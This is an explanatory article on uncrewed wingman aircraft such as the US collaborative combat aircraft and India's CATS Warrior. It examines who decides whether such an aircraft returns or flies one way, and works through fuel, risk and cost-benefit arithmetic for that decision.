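# Return or one-way mission: who decides the loss of an uncrewed wingman

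## Where the idea of a wingman that may be spent came from

An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft with no pilot on board that flies as part of a crewed fighter's formation and uses its own software to carry out orders. The US Air Force calls its version the collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA, and ordered the first two types into production in June 2026. Because a wingman carries no crew and costs much less than a fighter, commanders can send it on missions where they would hesitate to send a crew, including missions from which it will not return.

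In July 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, gave an early public account of who would decide whether an uncrewed wingman returned. He was discussing Skyborg, a programme for cheap jet aircraft that artificial intelligence would fly alongside fighters. *U.S. Air Force Launches Three-Year Fielding Plan For Skyborg Weapons* (Trimble, 2020), an Aviation Week article, reports that Roper expected the fighter pilots to decide, depending on the mission, whether a Skyborg landed with them to fight again or had reached "the end of its life" and would go "on a one-way mission". This was a forecast, since Roper's acquisition role gave him no say over how combat units would delegate such a decision.

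The forecast rested on Roper's expectation that people would come to think of Skyborgs "more like reusable weapons". They would count as part of the load-out of a formation of four F-22 fighters, meaning the missiles and equipment that the fighters take into combat. Their engines would be rated for only a fraction of the life of a crewed aircraft's engine. Once Skyborgs had made their allotted take-offs and landings, the Air Force would "attrit them out of the force as targets", presumably for live-fire practice, and buy replacements at a steady rate.

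Little is lost if an aircraft with one flight left in its engine does not return, and a maintenance log could be enough to decide the matter before take-off. But Roper also said that a pilot might judge a target important enough to justify losing a Skyborg that still had service life in it. A log is not enough for that decision, because someone has to compare the target with everything the aircraft could still do on later days.

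That December, Roper told the Defense Writers Group (2020), a forum for reporters, that attritable aircraft existed to take risks and that "AI has no fear". He expected opponents to attack the software with tricks and some Skyborgs to fail as a result, which he thought tolerable in an aircraft of that class. But he called a next-generation crewed fighter "a capital asset that we don't want to lose", and he wanted a human on hand there when the AI was being thwarted.

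Air forces had sacrificed aircraft before. In 1944 the US Army Air Forces packed worn-out B-17 bombers with explosives. A small crew took off in each bomber and parachuted out, and operators in a second aircraft steered the empty bomber by radio. In the early 2000s the planners of the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System expected to store its aircraft as "wooden rounds", like munitions that stay packed until they are needed in a war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Command Planner*.

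### Expendable, attritable, reusable

An expendable aircraft flies once, like a missile, and its designers plan for the loss from the start. The owners of a reusable aircraft expect it back from every flight and maintain it accordingly. An attritable aircraft falls between the two. It flies again if it survives, but it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it for a sufficient gain. Trimble described the category as blurring the line between a reusable drone and a single-use cruise missile.

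The Air Force has never held to one meaning of "attritable". The War Zone's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023) traces the word's wider use to a research project of the mid-2010s and says its definition has been "somewhat in flux" ever since. Some people defined it by a price band, others by the number of sorties an airframe should last. The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research library, described attritable systems as designed to give up qualities such as "reliability and reparability" to save money, according to a 2019 Defense News article preserved in *Skyborg* (2019), a thread on a pilots' forum. By December 2020, Defense News described Skyborg as reusable but cheap enough for the Air Force to tolerate combat losses financially and operationally.

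An aircraft can meet one of these definitions but not another. A contract can specify a price or a sortie count, but whether a loss is tolerable depends on the day and on what else the commander has left. Steve Fendley, who ran the drone division of the manufacturer Kratos, also saw a practical flaw in the sortie count. "I can't design an airplane to be good for five flights," he told The War Zone in 2021. His engineers designed to a cost and accepted the durability that resulted.

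By March 2023 the Air Force was backing away from the word "attritable". Major General Scott Jobe, who handled plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, told an industry conference that it was a common misconception to think of the CCA as attritable. He said the service would reuse these aircraft, and he preferred the phrase "affordable mass", meaning enough aircraft, at a low enough price, to change the odds in an air campaign. Brigadier General Dale White, who ran the fighter programmes, treated attritability as a commander's decision rather than a design feature, so the same airframe could be reusable on one mission and attritable on the next. In the transcript of the panel, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Advancements in Collaborative Combat Aircraft CONOPs* (2023), White imagines a commander accepting a riskier mission with the words "if it doesn't come back, I got it", which is about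 as close to a working definition as the service's own officers have come.

Manufacturers adjusted their language too. General Atomics told FlightGlobal in March 2025 that its aircraft was primarily reusable and "attrition tolerant". According to FlightGlobal's summary, both CCA builders thought a cheap reusable aircraft would cost less per mission than a disposable one, because the Air Force would have to buy far more of the disposable kind. The Air Force now plans for true expendables separately. In a September 2026 speech on the force of 2032, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink listed thousands of "autonomous one-way attack systems" for special operations troops separately from the CCAs, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

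### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Two layers of software take the place of a pilot on board. Flight autonomy, the safety-critical layer, keeps the aircraft flying within the speeds and manoeuvres that its airframe can bear. Mission autonomy, the layer above it, turns a pilot's order, such as to patrol an area, into tactics and tasks. General Mike Holmes, while head of Air Combat Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people would give the aircraft goals, tell it about its surroundings and rank its targets and actions, and that it would make more decisions on its own than the remotely piloted aircraft then in service.

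The design keeps the flight controls separate from the mission systems, so engineers can add a skill without testing all the flight controls again. Jobe compared this to a telephone and its apps in a briefing that the Air Force published as *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022). The first skills were modest. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg* describes how two MQ-20 Avenger drones flew together under Skyborg software in October 2021. They exchanged messages, followed navigation commands and stayed inside geofences (map boundaries that the software must not cross) while people monitored both from a ground station. Jobe promised similar behaviour for the early CCAs, which would fly to a point, orbit, patrol, calculate fuel and keep out of some areas.

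David Alexander, president of the aircraft business at General Atomics, told the 2023 panel that his company had built a "firewall" between the layers for its Skyborg work. It blocked any command from the autonomy software that fell outside set limits, such as one to fly upside down or over Los Angeles airport. This let engineers revise the mission software often without going back to an airworthiness panel each time or losing the aircraft to a bad revision. Roper had made a similar argument about the AI that the Air Force tried on a U-2 spy plane in December 2020. He said that if designers wall the AI off properly, its failures become a mission risk instead of a safety risk, and military people already know how to weigh mission risk.

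The checkpoint in this design exists partly to prevent the loss of the aircraft, so if applied literally it would block an order for a one-way mission. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which limits such an order may lift, perhaps a fuel reserve, and which must hold to the end, such as a geofence around a city. Nobody on the panel discussed this case.

### From Skyborg to the FQ-42 and FQ-44

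Roper coined the name Skyborg while running the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office between 2012 and 2017. The project then moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which called it Avatar. Roper, by then in charge of Air Force acquisition, changed the name back and created a programme office in October 2018. In March 2019 the Air Force asked industry for ideas and set a target for a first usable prototype of "as early as 2023" (U.S. Air Force, *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative*, 2019).

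Skyborg received fairly little money. In July 2020 the Air Force chose Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman to compete for up to $400 million in orders, as Host (2020) reported for Janes. In December it paid all but Northrop Grumman to build prototypes. By November 2022 the Air Force had flown Skyborg's autonomy core on four different aircraft, but the programme lacked a permanent budget line and a mission. Trimble wrote in *The Weekly Debrief* that it "needs a home". Skyborg was still not operational at the end of 2023, its target year.

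The CCA programme took over Skyborg. White told reporters in November 2022 that Skyborg's autonomy core would be a "direct lift" into the new programme, and AFRL now lists Skyborg as concluded and handed over. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave planners a working figure of 1,000 CCAs, assuming two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s.

On 16 June 2026, a month after General Atomics announced that it had paired an F-35 with one of its MQ-20 drones, the Air Force picked the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44 for production, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. The F stands for fighter and the Q for unmanned aircraft, and a Y in front marks a prototype, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* explains. The Air Force bought the mission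 autonomy separately, from a pool of six vendors, and intends to name a main supplier by summer 2027. It plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

Meink raised the pace in September, when he announced a goal of at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. Some reports give a figure of 1,000 for the same year, which includes 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper successor to the MQ-9 Reaper drone (MeriTalk, *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*). The goal depends on Congress, which had not yet approved the $996.5 million that the Air Force requested to start buying CCAs in fiscal 2027. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December 2026.

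A wingman armed with air-to-air missiles can attack and still fly home, and prototypes have now fired such missiles in tests. On 22 September, Singsit (2026) reported in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* that the Air Force had taken delivery of an FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. By then, Anduril's aircraft had fired an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target. The General Atomics prototype has since become the first CCA to fire one from an internal weapons bay, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, as Stassis (2026) reported for Defense News on 1 December.

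These aircraft also have longer service lives than the ones Roper had in mind. Anduril chose a Williams FJ44, a business-jet engine that civil regulators have certified and that has logged millions of flight hours. Jobe said in 2023 that the service life was still undecided but might be five, ten or fifteen years, and that some aircraft might stay packed away until a combat mission. Few will therefore reach a scheduled last flight, when a one-way mission would give up almost no service life. That leaves the harder half of Roper's case, in which a target is worth losing an aircraft with years left in it.

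### Whether the choice is still the pilot's

Official accounts of who decides have changed as well. At the March 2023 panel, Jobe placed the decision about risk "at the mission command or at the combined forces air component commander level". The air component commander directs the whole coalition air campaign. White said a commander on the ground makes the decision during mission planning, at the start of each mission.

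In White's version, the decision also comes earlier. Roper's wording suggests that the pilot decides during the mission, whereas White has a commander decide before take-off and equip the aircraft accordingly, perhaps leaving off a valuable sensor. If a pilot then decides in flight to sacrifice a fully equipped aircraft, the loss is larger than the planners had accepted.

Jobe's phrase could still include a pilot, since a mission commander may well be flying in the formation. In 2025, Anduril was even less specific about who decides, describing its aircraft as meant for reuse but cheap enough for "frontline commanders" to send one way if they needed to. Still, both generals placed the decision higher in the chain of command than Roper had.

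By September 2026 the public discussion had turned to the next batch of aircraft, Increment 2. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, asked whether those should be "more attritable/expendable or more exquisite", according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. He thought it was too early to say until the service had some experience with the first batch.

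## How a flight becomes one-way

A one-way mission is a flight from which the commander does not intend the aircraft to return, whether or not it strikes anything. An air force can give up an uncrewed wingman by sending it too far to get back, sending it within reach of enemy weapons, ordering it to crash into a target, or having its own forces destroy it. Each involves a different decision and leaves a different amount of time to cancel it. India's CATS Warrior is a useful example because its maker has described both return and one-way flights for it.

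### India's CATS Warrior

Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, is developing the Warrior with its own money as part of its Combat Air Teaming System (CATS). A crewed two-seat fighter, such as a Tejas or a Su-30MKI, would be the "mothership" and stay inside Indian airspace. After a briefing at HAL's headquarters, Shukla reported in *CATS* (2022) that four or more Warriors would fly ahead, and that one pilot or a crew of two would direct them over a data link. HAL wanted to keep crews out of hostile airspace after Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 in February 2019 and captured its pilot.

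According to Shukla, a Warrior could strike ground targets up to 300 km inside enemy territory and fly home. If it did not have to return, it could fly 900 to 1,000 km on what he called a "suicide mission".

Other published figures put the return distance slightly higher and the one-way distance lower. The Warrior's listed range is 700 km, and its combat radius, the farthest it can fly out and still return, is 350 km. GBP's *HAL shows off futuristic CATS Warrior prototype* also gives 350 km as the radius HAL was seeking. This radius is exactly half the range, so it leaves no fuel for combat, waiting or a missed landing.

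For one-way use, some accounts give 700 km and others 800 km. The lower figure is the listed range flown in one direction. An aircraft with that range could not fly 800 km, because it would run out of fuel 100 km short of the target even if it burned its whole reserve. Alpha Defense's *HAL CATS Warrior* avoids the contradiction by giving the range as about 800 km. Business Standard's *CATS Warrior* describes strikes after a flight of nearly 700 km into enemy territory but does not mention whether the aircraft returns, which the listed range would not allow.

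These numbers probably describe different versions or loads. The aircraft in Shukla's account weighed 1.6 tonnes. D. K. Sunil, then HAL's chairman, told The Indian Express in April 2026 that the company was building a 3-tonne prototype and would go on to 5 and 7 tonnes (interview reproduced in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings*, 2026). The 700 km range can therefore illustrate the fuel arithmetic, but nobody has measured it in flight.

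No Warrior has flown. HAL ran the engines of a full-scale demonstrator on the ground in January 2025, and according to ThePrint's *Designed for assisting fighter aircraft, HAL CATS likely to take first flight* (2025), it was expected to fly by the end of that year. In May 2026 Sunil's successor, Ravi Kota, told investors that HAL was now building the aircraft that would fly and expected a flight "next year, not this year", though he qualified this with "maybe", according to the transcript of HAL's *4QFY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). In early December AktienCheck's *HAL Aktie*, a page for German investors, still gave 2027, attributed the delay to the flight-control software and the integration of weapons, and reported no firm order.

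HAL has said little about who would choose between the two kinds of flight. Its chairman in 2022, R. Madhavan, told Shukla that each Warrior would cost about 400 million rupees, a little over $5 million at the time, "which could be written off depending upon the importance of the mission". He did not say who would judge that importance. The mothership's crew would be best placed to send the command, but that does not give them the right to send it. Sunil's remark in 2026 that the aircraft "will be remotely piloted" does not settle who would decide either. The Indian Air Force would have to make the rule, since HAL only builds the aircraft.

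### Flying past the point of no return

The point of no return is the place or moment after which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to reach a landing site. A planner can choose a target beyond that point before take-off, or a pilot can let the aircraft fly past it.

The Warrior has a listed range of 700 km. With an assumed reserve of 70 km, it can fly 630 km before using the reserve. If it flies straight out and returns to the same base, it must turn back within 315 km, about 24 minutes into the flight at its listed cruise speed of 790 km/h.

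A landing site 150 km forward along the route shortens the journey back. An aircraft that flies out some distance *d* now needs only *d* − 150 km to reach a runway, so:

*d* + (*d* − 150) = 630, which gives *d* = 390 km.

The forward site lies 150 km closer to the target but moves the turning point by only 75 km, because the aircraft has to fly each extra kilometre twice.

Waiting brings the turning point closer. Ten minutes of circling at 790 km/h uses about 132 km of range. That leaves 498 km, so without a forward site the aircraft must turn back by about 249 km. Slowing from Mach 0.7 to Mach 0.6 while circling would raise that limit to about 259 km, assuming the same fuel burned per kilometre. With both the forward site and the ten-minute wait, the turning point is about 324 km, slightly further out than with neither.

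A steady 100 km/h wind along the route, in either direction, reduces the 315 km limit by only about 5 km, because the aircraft gains on one leg nearly as much as it loses on the other. Flying low, dodging missiles or accelerating hard would usually reduce it far more, and a planner can't know in advance how much of that a mission will need.

A pilot who waits for a target to be confirmed may make the flight one-way without deciding to. Suppose the pilot has a Warrior circle 280 km out, 35 km short of its original turning point, while someone confirms the target. The aircraft has 350 km of usable range left and needs 280 km to get home, so it can circle for only 70 km, or a little over five minutes. After that it cannot return with its reserve intact, even though it is no nearer the target. Spending the reserve adds about five minutes.

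For this reason a cockpit display that counted down the minutes left to circle would be more useful than a line on a map. The software's default action when the count reached zero would also matter. A distracted pilot would lose the target if the software turned the aircraft for home unless the pilot objected, and would lose the aircraft if it kept circling until the pilot gave an order. Whoever chose the default would therefore have made part of the decision before take-off.

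Until the aircraft reaches the point of no return, the pilot can undo the decision by calling it back. After that, the pilot can bring it back only if something changes, such as a tanker or a closer runway becoming available, or permission being given to use the fuel reserve.

The order to turn back also has to reach the aircraft. According to published descriptions, the mothership can control the Warrior from up to 150 km away. If the Warrior flies 315 km beyond the border while the mothership stays near it, another aircraft or a satellite would have to relay the order. Without a relay, the pilot's last chance to change the plan could come well before the fuel runs short.

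A long-range weapon can make the one-way flight unnecessary. In Shukla's account, a Warrior could release a pod of small attack drones about 200 km from the target. The pod would glide for about 100 km and the drones would fly the rest. A Warrior that turned back at 315 km could then hit a target 515 km away and still return home. The drones carry very small warheads, though, so they would not work against every target. HAL now also plans a much larger Warrior, 14.7 metres long instead of 9.1, and has drawn it carrying a BrahMos-NG missile, according to Indian Defense News' *HAL To Unveil Expanded CATS Portfolio At Aero India 2027*. The missile would cover the last stretch, so there would be less reason to send the aircraft beyond its return radius.

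### Accepting exposure to enemy fire

An aircraft with plenty of fuel may still not return because someone sent it where the enemy could shoot at it. Indian Defense News' *HAL’s CATS Warrior UCAV Moves Towards Flight Readiness* (2026) lists decoy work among the Warrior's high-risk missions, and Business Today's *Boost to Atmanirbhar Bharat* (2025) includes absorbing enemy fire among its tasks. A decoy does its job when the enemy shoots at it, even if the shot misses, and a decoy that survives can draw a second missile.

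A commander can accept this exposure when planning the mission, or a pilot can accept it in flight. They decide how much danger the task is worth without knowing the outcome. They can cancel freely until the aircraft comes within range of the defences. After that, turning back still helps, but the same defences may fire on the aircraft on its way out. Once a missile has been launched at the aircraft, cancelling no longer helps, and its survival depends on manoeuvring and jamming.

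Fuel sets a definite point beyond which an aircraft cannot return, but the risk of being shot down has no such point, so it is easy to keep accepting a little more. Suppose each pass over a defended area carries a 10 per cent chance of loss, independent of the others. A pilot might reasonably accept that for one pass. After seven passes, the chance that the aircraft has survived is about 48 per cent, so it is more likely than not to have been lost, although nobody ordered its loss.

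A sensible check before each pass is whether it is worth its own risk. Earlier passes don't make the next one safer or oblige anyone to continue.

### Crashing the aircraft into a target

A flight can become one-way when the person in command decides to use the aircraft itself as the weapon. That order is also legally an attack. The decision can be part of the plan from the start or come late in the flight, perhaps because the wingman has used up its missiles.

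Such an order has two deadlines, one for sparing the target and one for saving the aircraft. If the link works, the pilot can spare the target for as long as the aircraft can still pull away. Time is short at the end because an aircraft at 790 km/h covers about 2.2 km in ten seconds. The deadline for saving the aircraft may pass long before then.

With the same 700 km range and 70 km reserve, the Warrior can fly home if the target is 250 km from base and the pilot cancels just before impact. If the target is 600 km away, cancelling spares the people there, but the aircraft has fuel for only 100 km, including its reserve, and will come down somewhere else. A pilot who expects to cancel some attacks at the last minute therefore has a reason to prefer nearer targets, or to plan where a wingman should go when it can neither strike nor return.

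As a fallback, the Warrior concept also lets operators crash the aircraft into a target if it cannot get back to friendly territory. That makes some sense, because the air force has already lost the aircraft and gives up nothing more by using it. But it also means that if a pilot waits too long and lets the fuel run down, an attack could then seem to have no downside. The attack would lose no additional aircraft, but the lack of fuel has no bearing on whether the target justifies it.

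### Destruction by one's own side

An air force may also destroy a wingman that could have kept flying, usually because leaving it intact would do more harm than destroying it. The aircraft might come down where the enemy could study its sensors and software, or be out of control and heading for a town. Russian forces reportedly shot down their own S-70 drone over Ukraine in 2024.

Someone has to decide whether the danger is real and whether there is still time to regain control. This decision normally comes during the flight, after something has gone wrong, and the person able to shoot the wingman down may not be the pilot who was commanding it. They can still spare the aircraft until they fire a missile or set off a destruct charge, but each minute of waiting may bring it closer to the place they want to keep it from.

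The decision to lose an aircraft can also be routine. Under Roper's plan to use worn-out Skyborgs as targets, their own side would have chosen to destroy them. A scheduler could have made that choice weeks before the flight and cancelled it at any time before the first shot.

### Accepting risk and excluding return

An order excludes return if the aircraft would not land even when the enemy never fires and nothing breaks. If the aircraft would land under those conditions, the order only accepts risk. Sending a Warrior 300 km into defended airspace with fuel for the trip home accepts risk, while sending it 900 km with no runway in reach excludes return.

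White's imagined commander accepts the risk of losing the aircraft, whereas Roper's "one-way mission" rules out its return. The two are easy to confuse because both treat the aircraft as something the force can tolerate losing.

A return mission differs from a one-way mission even when the wingman is very unlikely to survive. An aircraft with enough fuel to return can still come back if the target moves, the intelligence turns out to be wrong or a ceasefire begins. It seems right for a budget office to count a wingman with a 2 per cent chance of getting through as lost, but about one such aircraft in fifty will land and can fly again. An aircraft past its point of no return cannot come back, however weak the defences turn out to be.

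A commander who has accepted the first kind of order has therefore not accepted the second, and a pilot is most likely to slip from one into the other during the long wait. The wording of an order can prevent this. "Enter the defended area, but turn back with the reserve intact" allows the pilot to risk the aircraft against enemy missiles, but not to use up the reserve by circling.

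## Weighing the aircraft against what its loss would buy

A commander who sends an aircraft on a one-way mission gives up everything it could have done on later missions. To justify that loss, the one-way flight has to achieve more than a return flight would against the same target. It might, because the aircraft can fly farther, wait longer, or continue through defences that would otherwise force it to turn back.

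### The comparison

Let *V* be the value of success and *C* what the aircraft is worth to the force if it comes back. A one-way flight succeeds with probability *p*₁, and the aircraft is gone whatever happens. A return flight succeeds with probability *p*₀, and the aircraft survives it with probability *s*. On average the one-way flight yields *p*₁*V* and the return flight yields *p*₀*V* + *sC*, so the one-way flight is the better choice when:

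(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *s* × *C*

The left side is the extra success gained from a one-way flight. The right side is the aircraft's value multiplied by its chance of surviving a return mission, because it might be lost on that mission anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₀ is 0.5 and *s* is 0.7. If a returned aircraft is worth $2.5 million, the one-way flight gives up an average of $1.75 million to raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so *V* must exceed about $5.8 million. If the aircraft is worth $25 million, *V* must exceed about $58 million. Doubling *C* to account for scarce replacements also doubles the threshold.

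A target below the threshold may still be worth a return flight. For the $2.5 million aircraft, a return flight carries an average loss of $750,000 and has an even chance of success, so it is worthwhile once *V* exceeds $1.5 million. The commander should therefore send the aircraft on a return flight for targets worth between $1.5 million and $5.8 million.

The threshold rises if a second wingman is available. Two return flights with independent chances would succeed at least once 75 per cent of the time and lose 0.6 of an aircraft on average. The one-way flight succeeds 80 per cent of the time and loses one aircraft. It adds five percentage points of success but loses an extra 0.4 of an aircraft on average, so *V* must exceed eight times *C* to justify it.

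| Worth of a returned aircraft (invented) | *V* needed to beat one return flight | *V* needed to beat two return flights |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $5.8 million | $20 million |
| $5 million | $11.7 million | $40 million |
| $25 million | $58.3 million | $200 million |
| $50 million | $116.7 million | $400 million |

A cruise missile may cost less than an uncrewed wingman. *Attritable Aircraft*, Dean's article for European Security & Defence, gives a 2019 estimate of $2 million for the Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos, and calls that roughly twice the price of a cruise missile. If the missile is as likely to destroy the target, a commander should fire the missile, however valuable the target is.

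Dean proposes instead that a loss is acceptable if the operator gains more from the exchange than the adversary does. His example is a sophisticated drone traded for an air-defence node whose destruction lets other aircraft through. This test can approve flights that the formula rejects. Suppose the node is worth $20 million and the drone $10 million. The trade favours the attacker, but with the chances used above, a one-way flight nets $6 million on average and a return flight nets $7 million. The attacker would therefore do better with a return flight, which has a good chance of bringing the drone back.

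### What belongs in *C*

The purchase price is only a starting point for *C*, because an aircraft loses value as it uses up its service life. A $25 million aircraft with a tenth of its flying hours left might be worth about $2.5 million, the same as a new aircraft of a much cheaper type. In Breaking Defense's *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today’s assumptions*, Matthew Milas, president of Honeywell Defense & Space, says he expects most uncrewed wingmen to have plenty of life left, because operators will want to service them after a mission and fly them again.

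The payload can be worth more than the airframe. The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone flown remotely by a crew on the ground. The last ones the US Air Force bought cost $16 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*. Major General Christopher Niemi, who works on the service's future forces, told senators in May 2026 that a Reaper with a full set of sensors can cost up to $50 million. Defence Industry Europe reported that planners want crews to be able to remove the expensive sensors quickly from the Reaper's successor before a high-risk mission. Removing them lowers *C*, but it also lowers the chance of success if the mission needs them.

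Replacement time can push *C* well above the price. According to Dean, a 2020 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, estimated that a factory might build an attritable aircraft in weeks, compared with 18 months for a crewed one. If that were so, *C* would be little more than the price. But Milas said in July 2026 that commercial, business and military aviation were competing for the same castings, forgings and bearings, and that adding American suppliers would not meet the demand in the near term. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* warns that an air force taking heavy losses against China could wait far longer than two to three years for extra aircraft.

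Scarcity can make a lost aircraft much more expensive to replace, as the MQ-9A Reaper shows. General Atomics closed its production line in 2025 and had fewer than ten new or company-owned aircraft left to sell. The larger successor, the MQ-9B, costs around $30 million in standard form. A planner who valued a lost Reaper at the old price of $16 million would therefore set the threshold for accepting its loss at about half the cost of replacing it with an MQ-9B.

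The last item is what an enemy could learn from the wreck. A planner should count it only to the extent that bringing the aircraft home would prevent it. An enemy may learn less from a wingman that burns up in its target than from one shot down on the way back, which would favour the one-way flight.

### What belongs in *V*

*V* covers everything that follows from success, including what other forces can then do. In Dean's example, most of the value comes from the aircraft that later fly through the gap, and little from the destroyed equipment.

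The gain from losing an uncrewed aircraft also includes less danger to crews, which was Roper's main argument for such aircraft. "We can take risk with some systems to keep others safer," he told Defense News (2019), describing formations with uncrewed sensors in front and crewed aircraft behind. He also spoke to Lye of Airforce Technology about taking "measured risk" with attritable aircraft to protect high-value ones.

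Keeping a crew from being shot down also avoids having to rescue them. Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026. US forces deliberately destroyed two MC-130J transports that had supported the search for its crew, and a rescue helicopter came back damaged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general also recorded that US forces destroyed four AH-6 helicopters during rescue operations. An estimate of *V* that counted only the fighter and its crew would leave out these rescue losses.

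Crew safety belongs in *V* only if it depends on the mission succeeding. A decoy might protect the fighters behind it even if it never finds its target. If a one-way flight gives that protection and a return flight does not, the planner should add the protection's value separately to the left side of the formula.

### Who can know which terms

The pilot is often best placed to judge the three probabilities. The pilot may know that a missile battery has just begun firing, that the wingman has one weapon left, or that the wingman is damaged and may not get home. A headquarters hundreds of kilometres away learns this late or not at all.

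The pilot's estimates will still be rough, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the return flight's chance of success is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the threshold for the $2.5 million aircraft triples to $17.5 million, and few people under fire could tell those two chances apart. Pilots may also choose to see less of the information they would need. According to MOAA, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, told a panel that pilots new to the CCA wanted all the data about it, but began to say "Nah, I don't need to see that" as they grew comfortable. Seeing less data probably helps them fly their own aircraft, but it gives them less information for estimating whether the wingman would survive the trip home.

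A pilot in flight can't work out *C*, because it depends on how many aircraft remain, when more will arrive, what other commanders need them for and how secret the payload is, all of which a headquarters tracks. The pilot and the headquarters each know part of *V*. The pilot can see that a radar threatens the formation, while the headquarters knows whether forty bombers will follow the same route an hour later.

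Rearranging the formula separates these kinds of knowledge:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *s* > *C* ÷ *V*

Before take-off, a headquarters can divide the value of the aircraft by the value of success and send the pilot the result for each class of target. If the aircraft is worth $25 million and success $100 million, the number is 0.25. The pilot multiplies this by the chance of getting the aircraft home to find how much a one-way flight must improve the chance of success. If the aircraft has a 70 per cent chance of returning, the improvement must be at least 17.5 percentage points. If damage cuts that chance to 20 per cent, five points are enough. A pilot who exaggerates the danger of the trip home will therefore give up aircraft too readily. The headquarters' number can also go out of date, since losing several wingmen in the morning makes the remaining ones worth more by the afternoon.

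### From "a couple million bucks" to as much as $30 million

In May 2019 Roper predicted that a Valkyrie built in volume would cost "a couple million bucks", when an F-35A or F-15EX was expected to cost about $80 million, or about 40 times as much. Kratos based its own $2 million estimate on a contract for 100 aircraft and left out sensors and other payloads.

Trevithick (2026) reports in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* that the Valkyrie now costs roughly $6 million to $8 million, depending on its configuration, and that this price still excludes certain mission systems. That is three to four times the 2019 figure, and inflation accounts for less than $1 million of the increase.

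The Air Force chose different types of aircraft for production, in a higher price class. Kendall's goal was about a third of the price of an F-35, or around $30 million or less. In March 2026 Helfrich said the programme was "doing much better than that" but declined to give a price, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They're Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. The latest F-35s average about $101 million including the engine, so a third would be about $34 million. The magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* reports other estimates for the programme, ranging from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft.

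The Air Force's request for $996.5 million does not establish the price of each aircraft, because it gives no quantity. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated in *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* that the money would cover around 40 aircraft if the price fell below $25 million. Sharp, an analyst, told DefenseScoop (2026) to expect about 30, since early aircraft usually cost more than later ones. Dividing the request by 30 gives about $33 million each, but the request also covers initial spare parts, so the aircraft should cost less than that.

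With the same invented chances, a $2 million aircraft needs a target worth about $4.7 million, a $7 million Valkyrie needs one worth about $16 million, and a $30 million CCA needs one worth $70 million. A pilot can find targets worth $5 million on many missions, but far fewer worth $70 million. Roper's forecast about pilots came a year after his price estimate.

A CCA may also be worth more than its price. White, by then a full general in charge of the programme, said in March 2026 that the Air Force was still learning how much these aircraft could do in place of crewed ones, and that this "changes the landscape of how we view cost". A wingman that can replace a fighter on some missions is a more serious loss, even if its price stays the same.

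### The losses commanders have accepted

No air force has published losses of uncrewed wingmen in combat, so the Reaper is the closest comparison. It is much slower, and its commanders accepted its exposure to enemy fire without ruling out its return.

The United States lost seven Reapers in the Yemen area between 15 March and 28 April 2025, during its campaign against the Houthis (Dunlop, 2025, *US lost 7 multi-million-dollar drones in Yemen area since March*). At about $30 million each, they cost about $210 million in total. The official who gave the number did not specify what had brought them down.

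Reaper losses in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, were much larger. Air Force Times (2026) reported 24 by May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reported at least 45 by mid-August, about a quarter of the roughly 185 that the Air Force and Marine Corps had owned before the war. The Marines had lost none of their 20, so the Air Force had lost about 27 per cent of its Reapers. In Air Force reports going back to 2021, Task & Purpose found 12 Reapers lost to non-combat accidents.

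In October the Congressional Research Service still listed 45, relying on the August reporting. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* that these made up more than half of the 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war, and that the total had nearly doubled since May.

These counts do not give the chance of losing a Reaper on any one flight, because the military has not published the number of flights, but they allow a very rough estimate of losses per day of patrolling. At the height of the air war, about a dozen Reaper patrols were over Iran at a time. Over 40 days, that would make 480 days of patrolling. If all 24 losses reported by May had come from those patrols, the rate would be one loss for every 20 days of patrolling. The true rate could be quite different, since some Reapers were hit on the ground, others crashed after their data links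 failed, and the number of patrols varied.

Commanders kept flying Reapers anyway. General Wilsbach told Congress in May that the Reaper was perhaps the "most valuable player" of the war. He said the service got a great deal of use from them without endangering its own people. In the formula, *V* was high, partly because no crew was on board. Reapers had also struck people approaching the downed F-15E's weapons officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources said those people were believed to be a threat.

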